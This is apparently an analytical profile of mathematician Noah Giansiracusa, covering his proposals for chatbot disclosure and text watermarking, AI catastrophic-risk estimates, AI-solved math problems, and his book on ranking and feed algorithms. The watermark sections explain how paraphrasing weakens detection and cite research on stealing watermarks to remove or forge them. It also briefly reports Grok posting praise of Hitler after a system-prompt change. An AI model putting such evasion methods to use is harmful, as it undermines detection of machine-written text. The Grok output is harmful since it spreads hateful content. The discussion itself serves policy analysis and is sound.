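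Giansiracusa was particularly concerned about Musk, who was reportedly planning a chatbot to counter ChatGPT's supposed "wokeness". Without disclosure, nobody could tell what that meant or which ideologies the new chatbot would promote. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot, Grok, posted praise of Hitler. By then xAI was publishing Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and readers soon found a new line telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI deleted the line and later blamed outdated code containing similar instructions, so the published prompt had given outsiders a useful lead but not the whole explanation.

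### How a text watermark works

The third duty is about detecting chatbot text, which some schools and publications were banning without a good way to recognize it. Giansiracusa called OpenAI's detection tool "terribly unreliable". In OpenAI's tests, it caught only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it in July 2023.

That tool looked for signs of machine authorship in finished text, whereas a watermark is added as the text is generated. Giansiracusa describes it only as a change in word frequencies too slight for users to notice, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues had set out a full method two months earlier in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each new word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green words more likely. The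 division looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.

Suppose that after "The dog likes to play" a model gives "fetch" a probability of 50%, and "chase" and "rough" 25% each. If only "chase" is green and the software multiplies its weight by four, the weights become 50, 100 and 25. The probability of "chase" rises to 57%, and that of "fetch" falls to 29%. If the preceding word were different, "fetch" might be green.

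To test a passage, the detector counts its green words. Someone who doesn't know the key will use about half green and half red. If $g$ of the $T$ words are green, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2},$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds one half. A watermarked passage of 200 words might have 150 green ones, giving a $z$ of about 7. If the detector flags everything above 4, it will wrongly flag about 3 in every 100,000 passages written by people.

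Paraphrasing weakens the signal because a new word is as likely to be red as green. Replacing a word also changes the green list for the next word, so that word may no longer be green even if it was kept. Suppose only 60 of the 200 words survive a rewrite with the word before them also unchanged. About 45 of those 60 are still green, as are about half of the other 140, for a total of 115. That gives a $z$ of 2.1, too low to flag.

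Rewriting 1,000 words in the same way would leave about 575 green ones and a $z$ of 4.7, which is enough to detect the watermark. In a follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues found they could still detect the watermark after people paraphrased the text, but needed about 800 tokens on average. A long school essay might therefore be detectable after rewriting, but a fake social media comment almost certainly wouldn't be.

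Predictable text is also hard to mark. If a question has one correct answer, the software can't swap in a green word without making the answer wrong.

### Mandatory watermarks and a public register

Giansiracusa wanted companies to register each chatbot and its watermark with a federal agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission. Anyone could then paste text into a public website and see which chatbots had probably written it.

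He was right that a watermark need not bother users. Google built one into its Gemini chatbot and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that, across nearly 20 million responses, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. He also wrote that OpenAI might soon adopt watermarking, but in August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had kept a finished tool unreleased for about a year. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. This is a good argument for a mandate, since a rule covering every company would remove the risk of losing users to rivals without watermarks.

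A watermarking mandate is hard to apply to open-weight models because people can download them, run them themselves and leave out the watermarking step. OpenAI also acknowledged that translating the text or rewording it with another model could defeat its method.

The register would also increase false positives. If a detector wrongly flags 3 in 100,000 human passages when checking for one watermark, a site that checks each passage against 1,000 registered watermarks would wrongly flag about 3% of them. A teacher who checked 100 honest essays could expect about three false accusations. Raising the threshold from 4 to about 5.4 would restore the original error rate, but a 200-word passage would then need about 138 green words to be flagged instead of 128, so it would be easier to evade detection by paraphrasing.

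An open website would also help cheats, who could keep editing their text until it passed. An agency could limit the number of searches, but then fewer people could use the site. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that for under $50 an attacker could learn enough about several watermarks to remove them, or to imitate them in text that the chatbot never wrote.

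The EU's AI Act comes closest to the proposed mandate. It requires providers to mark artificial text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable way, as far as is technically feasible. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature postponed to August 2026, requires large providers to offer a free detection tool, much like the public website Giansiracusa proposed. But it covers only images, video and sound, while his proposal was entirely about text. The United States has no federal register of the kind he described.

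### A "slim but nonzero" chance

Giansiracusa argues that controlling chatbots is hard enough without getting caught up in wider AI legislation. The essay mentions catastrophe once, in a list of what such legislation would have to cover: autonomous weapons, facial recognition, self-driving cars, discriminatory algorithms, the economic effects of automation, and the "slim but nonzero chance" of a catastrophe that some people fear AI could cause. He gives no number or time frame and doesn't explain why he considers the chance slim. The essay came out five days before the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so it isn't a reply to that campaign.

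Giansiracusa argues that chatbot rules shouldn't have to wait for laws on catastrophic risk, though he doesn't say governments should ignore that risk or delay those laws. Experience in the EU and California supports his argument. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, mostly with single-purpose systems in mind, and as Giansiracusa observed, ChatGPT upended that plan. The duties for general-purpose models took effect more than two years after his essay. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the training-data law on September 28, 2024, and the next day vetoed SB 1047, a much more ambitious bill on catastrophic risk. If the training-data law had been part of SB 1047, it would have failed too.

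But Newsom signed a slimmer bill on catastrophic risk, SB 53, only a year later. It took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as the training-data law. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, requires reports of serious safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Both laws rely heavily on disclosure, as Giansiracusa's proposals do, but the list of training sources and guide to good answers he proposes won't show the public whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

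Putting chatbot rules first has a weakness. The rules separate chatbots from the rest of AI, but the models behind chatbots now also write software and act on their own as agents. If lawmakers have time for only one bill on these models, one about political slant and classroom cheating may not be the best choice. California managed both, so lawmakers don't always have to choose.

It has also become harder to assume that the risk is "slim". In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released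 safely. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and people who choose to work on AI safety may be more worried than most, but few people would call a one-in-ten chance slim. If Hubinger is anywhere near right, laws on catastrophic risk are urgent, though that is no reason to delay watermarks.

### AI hype and the mathematics of 2026

AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Giansiracusa has published little on hype or catastrophic risk, though he may have said more in talks and on social media. His closest criticism of hype is his doubt about particular uses of AI, such as the video lie detectors in his 2021 book. The 2023 essay expresses no skepticism about chatbots' abilities. It describes computers that write "as fluently as people. Or even better", and it uses "gold rush" to describe the industry's behavior, not the technology.

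Giansiracusa now cohosts the podcast *Breaking Math* with Autumn Phaneuf, and AI comes up often. The 2026 episodes listed in Play Podcasts' *Breaking Math Podcast* include one with mathematician Ravi Vakil on the danger of AI-generated papers flooding the field, and one with Lauren Williams on a project testing whether AI can produce genuine proofs. In *Rise of the Robots*, Giansiracusa and Phaneuf interviewed author Martin Ford about automation and jobs. The episode notes mostly describe the guests' views, which aren't necessarily Giansiracusa's.

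The most relevant episode, Breaking Math's *AI Solves 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* (2026), is about a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you place $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In an ordinary square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1. But it has 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both $5^2 + 0^2$ and $3^2 + 4^2$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five puts those 12 at distance 1, which raises the number of unit pairs from about $2n$ to about $6n$. Using a distance whose square is a sum of two squares in more ways gives even more unit pairs.

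Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could have many more unit pairs than such grids. More precisely, for any exponent above 1, the number of unit pairs should stay below $n$ raised to that exponent once $n$ is large enough. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 with an infinite family of arrangements that use richer number systems. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have been published in a top journal if people had done it alone.

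The podcast's guest, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, was involved in the OpenAI project and also thought the result might merit a top journal. In Breaking Math's *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?*, Giansiracusa's cohost credits the model's patience, breadth and readiness to try many problems. She also writes that AI "cannot understand something for you", so people still have to check proofs and work out what they mean. Her summary doesn't show how far Giansiracusa agrees.

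A larger result followed on September 8. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a tiny part of the fluid reaches infinite speed. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

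Four years earlier, Giansiracusa had prompted GPT-3 with a headline about a solved millennium problem and got a fluent but false news story. A prediction then that AI would solve one by 2026 would have sounded like hype. It is hard to say whether the result should change his view of catastrophic risk. It counts against the argument that the risk is slim because AI is too weak to be dangerous, but he never gave that as his reason for thinking the risk slim.

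His explanation of GPT-3's mistake, that its training didn't favor truth, holds up better. The Navier–Stokes proof didn't depend on training to be correct, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow logically, but there is no comparable check for news stories.

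## Robin Hood Math and public understanding of algorithms, 2025 to 2026

*Robin Hood Math* (August 2025), Giansiracusa's second book for general readers, is about what people can do themselves, whereas his proposals for Facebook's feed and for chatbots needed a company or a legislature to act. He argues that companies and government agencies use fairly simple formulas to score, rank and influence people, and that anyone can learn and use these formulas too. The title refers to taking "the power of math from the rich" and giving it to the poor.

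In *Ruled by Numbers*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, Giansiracusa uses "numerification" to mean assigning numbers to complex human acts. One hospice chaplain in Minneapolis earns one "productivity point" for visiting a dying patient and 1.75 for taking part in a funeral. The US disaster agency, FEMA, has valued a statistical life at $7.5 million, and the Environmental Protection Agency uses $10 million. Giansiracusa accepts that a government or a large company can't know everyone individually, and that learning the math "won't stop you from being seen as a number".

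### Reweighting the college rankings

Many of the book's formulas are weighted sums, like the one that orders Facebook's feed. The book's main example is the Best Colleges list published by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. In September 2023, after the magazine changed its weights, Brandeis University fell from 44th to 60th, although its president said its raw score was the same as the year before.

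In *Let's Reclaim Rankings*, an article adapted from the book, Giansiracusa explains how U.S. News ranks colleges. U.S. News first puts dollars, percentages and class sizes on one scale by converting each measurement to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a college is above or below average. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the colleges are.) The average graduation rate is about 55%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so a college that graduates 89.5% of its students gets a Z-score of 1.5. A college's overall score, $S$, is a weighted sum of its Z-scores.

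Peer assessment, a survey of administrators' opinions of other institutions, has the largest weight, 20%. Giansiracusa calls it a popularity contest. He also objects to the 6% weight on faculty salaries, which he sees as a measure of wealth. First-year retention and borrower debt get 5% each, and the student-faculty ratio gets 3%. He liked some of the 2023 changes, such as dropping alumni giving and putting more weight on the graduation rates of lower-income students. But the magazine also cut the weight on small classes from 8% to zero, which hurt Brandeis.

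Administrators may know things about other colleges that applicants don't, so peer assessment isn't worthless. Giansiracusa's more basic point is that no single set of weights suits every student. Suppose Alder College has a Z-score of 2 for reputation and −1 for small classes, while Birch College has 0 and 1.5. With 70% of the weight on reputation,

$$S_{\text{Alder}} = 0.7(2) + 0.3(-1) = 1.1, \qquad S_{\text{Birch}} = 0.7(0) + 0.3(1.5) = 0.45.$$

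With 70% of the weight on small classes instead, Alder gets −0.1 and Birch gets 1.05. Alder comes first whenever reputation has more than about 56% of the weight, so a student who would give it close to that much shouldn't rely much on the result. Giansiracusa advises readers to try several sets of weights and see whether the winner stays the same.

For people who don't want to calculate standard deviations, he suggests ranking the colleges on each factor and then taking a weighted sum of the ranks. The college with the lowest total wins. In his example, Georgetown beats UCLA and Tufts when city, weather, student-faculty ratio and basketball count equally. UCLA moves ahead when weather and basketball get 35% each.

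The shortcut has a flaw that he doesn't mention in the article. With 60% of the weight on reputation, Alder beats Birch with a lower total, 1.4 to 1.6. Adding Cedar College, which is third for reputation and falls between the other two on class size, pushes Alder to third on class size and raises its total to 1.8. Birch then wins with 1.6, even though Cedar finishes last with 2.6. Z-scores calculated from all US colleges avoid this, because adding a college to a student's shortlist doesn't change them.

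Choosing better weights also can't fix bad data. Columbia University reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, went through course directories, including archived copies, and put the figure between 62.7% and 66.9%. U.S. News removed Columbia from second place and ranked it 18th the next year. Students who cared most about small classes would have been misled the most, because weighting that factor heavily magnifies the error. The magazine later dropped class size and another factor on which Thaddeus had challenged Columbia's figures. Giansiracusa suspects damage control, though he admits the timing doesn't prove it.

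### Personal inflation and the odds of an interview

The Consumer Price Index, the usual measure of US inflation, is also a weighted sum. It covers 80,000 goods and services, weighted by what a typical household spends on them. Giansiracusa suggests replacing those weights with your own. Suppose housing goes up 6% and food 3%, while travel gets 2% cheaper. A renter who spends 50% of the budget on housing, 30% on food and 20% on travel has an inflation rate of

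$$0.5(6) + 0.3(3) + 0.2(-2) = 3.5\%.$$

A neighbor who owns a home outright and splits spending 10%, 40% and 50% has a rate of 0.8%. A 3% raise leaves the renter slightly worse off and the neighbor better off.

In *Robin Hood Maths*, the British edition of his book, Giansiracusa (2025) applies the mathematics of risk to a job search. If each application has a 5% chance of leading to an interview and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one interview from $n$ applications is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 64% for 20 applications and 87% for 40.

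But applications to similar jobs tend to fail together. Giansiracusa warns readers about covariance, which measures how far two outcomes move together. If $X$ and $Y$ are 1 when an application gets an interview and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = E[XY] - E[X]E[Y],$$

where $E$ means the average. Suppose all the applications go to one industry, which has a 50% chance of freezing its hiring. If there is no freeze, each application has a 10% chance, so the average is still 5%. The covariance of any two applications is now $0.5(0.1)^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.0025$, where before it was zero. That looks tiny, but it lowers the chance of at least one interview from 20 applications to 44%. Sending 40 raises it only to 49%, and no number of applications can get it above 50%. Splitting the 40 equally between two industries whose freezes are unrelated gives 69%.

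Giansiracusa suggests adding some applications to professional schools. Few job seekers know their odds well enough to trust the exact percentages, but the advice to diversify doesn't depend on them. In *How To Beat the Algorithms That Are Designed To Exploit Us*, he makes a similar point about risk in general, that the aim is a sensible estimate rather than an exact number.

### Junk food in the feed

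In August 2025, *Time* published an essay drawn from the book's material on social media. The Berkman Klein Center's *How the Secret Algorithms Behind Social Media Actually Work* reproduces a passage in which Giansiracusa compares poor content to junk food. When people click on it, the ranking algorithm shows them more of it, which makes it harder to resist, so they click again. He calls this a vicious cycle that can fill a feed with "digital dreck".

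The feed formula shows how this happens. In an illustration that Giansiracusa gave Bentley University, a comment is worth three points and watching a video is worth five. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of watching a political rant and a 10% chance of commenting on it. For a friend's vacation video the chances are 30% and 1%. The scores are

$$v_{\text{rant}} = 5(0.20) + 3(0.10) = 1.30, \qquad v_{\text{vacation}} = 5(0.30) + 3(0.01) = 1.53.$$

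The vacation video comes first. If the user argues under a few rants and the predicted chance of a comment doubles, the next rant scores 1.60 and moves to the top. If the user instead scrolls past them and both predictions halve, the next rant scores 0.65.

Science News Explores' *Understanding algorithms* quotes Giansiracusa as writing, "You can influence the Ps", meaning these probabilities. He advises not reacting at all to unwanted posts, because even an angry comment counts as interest. Berkman Klein Center's *Understanding algorithms* (2026) reports that he also recommends a wider variety of posts.

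One of the book's tips fits awkwardly with this. According to Publishers Weekly's 2025 review of *Robin Hood Math*, Giansiracusa recommends Facebook's angry-face reaction as a way to show displeasure without asking the algorithm for more. This works only if Facebook keeps the weight for anger at zero. Even then, Facebook's software could treat the reaction as a sign that the user is likely to comment on similar posts, so scrolling past is safer.

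### How far individual knowledge goes

Trade reviews of *Robin Hood Math* were warm. Publishers Weekly called the book "cogent and breezy" and thought it made a solid case that math can help people make more thoughtful decisions. Kirkus Reviews said it "reads like a good yarn" and praised its stories from politics and history. Neither review contains any reservations, but both are short, mostly describe the contents, and don't examine whether a reader who follows the advice can take back control from a platform.

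How much choice people have depends on who controls the formula. A student choosing a college can ignore the U.S. News ranking and use a different formula. An Amazon shopper can sort by price or customer rating, which helps because, in one study Giansiracusa cites, the best deal was 17th in the default order. But Amazon decides whether to keep offering those options. A borrower has less choice, since 90% of US lenders use FICO's credit score. FICO has disclosed that payment history has 35% of the weight and new credit 10%, and Giansiracusa concludes that avoiding late payments matters more than avoiding credit inquiries. He is probably right, but the percentages alone don't prove it. The effect on the score also depends on how much a late payment or an inquiry changes the factor it belongs to, and FICO keeps those details secret.

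On social media, users can influence the probabilities but not the weights. The user who scrolled past political rants brought the rants' score down to 0.65. But if the platform raises the value of a comment from 3 to 30, the value Facebook once gave some comments, the next rant scores 2.00 and the vacation video 1.80, which puts the rant back on top despite the user's efforts. Giansiracusa acknowledges in the Science News Explores article that the algorithms are "always changing", and without users' knowledge. Users also can't inspect the models that estimate the probabilities.

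Some of the advice also works less well the more people follow it. *Robin Hood Maths* promises to help readers make videos that score well under the formula. If every creator did this, viewers would have no more time to watch than before, and feeds would fill up with videos designed for the algorithm. Giansiracusa makes a similar criticism of college rankings, saying that colleges that knew the formula put their effort into gaming it. He argues that math that helps individuals also helps everyone. His example of people weighing the risks of vaccination supports this, but when creators compete for views, one creator's gain is largely another's loss.

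Giansiracusa told Bentley University that legislation is the only way to end this kind of manipulation, because the largest companies have a captive audience. He sees math as a way to recover some power until lawmakers act. This is a more modest and more convincing claim than the book's subtitle, *Take Control of the Algorithms That Run Your Life*.

Even the modest claim needs evidence that people act on what they learn. Giansiracusa's case rests on how the feed formula works, but many people who know junk food is unhealthy still eat it. A good test would teach the formula to a random half of a group of users, then compare the two halves' feeds and habits several months later. The results would still be hard to explain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that researchers are not close to fully observing the feedback between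 users and algorithms, partly because platforms give them too little access.

Companies and governments have begun to offer users more direct control. In June 2026, Instagram extended its topic controls from short videos to the main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Australia is considering a law that would let people opt out of ranking algorithms, according to Ammon News' *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). In the United States, Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers under legal pressure from nearly all the state attorneys general. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, point out that Meta had said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them. The agreement supports Giansiracusa's view that legal pressure can achieve changes that individual users can't.

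DiResta also helped build MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see and change how it chooses posts. It is closer to the control panel Giansiracusa wanted for Facebook than anything Meta offers, and it was built without a law requiring it. But only people with a Bluesky account can use it, so it doesn't help someone whose friends are all on Instagram.

### Award, podcasts and articles for teenagers

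In October 2025, Amstat News' *Joint Policy Board for Mathematics Communications Award* announced that Giansiracusa would receive the 2026 award for his books, media work and public engagement on the effects of algorithms. Four American mathematical and statistical societies give the $2,000 prize, which dates from 1988, for bringing mathematics to nonmathematical audiences.

Giansiracusa was a visiting scholar at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, when the book came out. In *About Noah*, he describes himself as a faculty associate at Harvard and says he has worked with the OECD, the World Trade Organization and congressional offices. Besides *Breaking Math*, he has cohosted the podcast *AI in Academia*, according to *Noah Giansiracusa*, a page from the speakers' agency Pande Lectures.

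In spring 2026 he took the book's ideas to Science News Explores, a magazine for teenagers. Its article on algorithms uses his example of a family choosing a dog. With equal weights on being good with children, guarding the house and exercise needs, the St. Bernard beats the golden retriever by 7 points to 6. Doubling the weight on being good with children puts the retriever ahead, 9 to 8.
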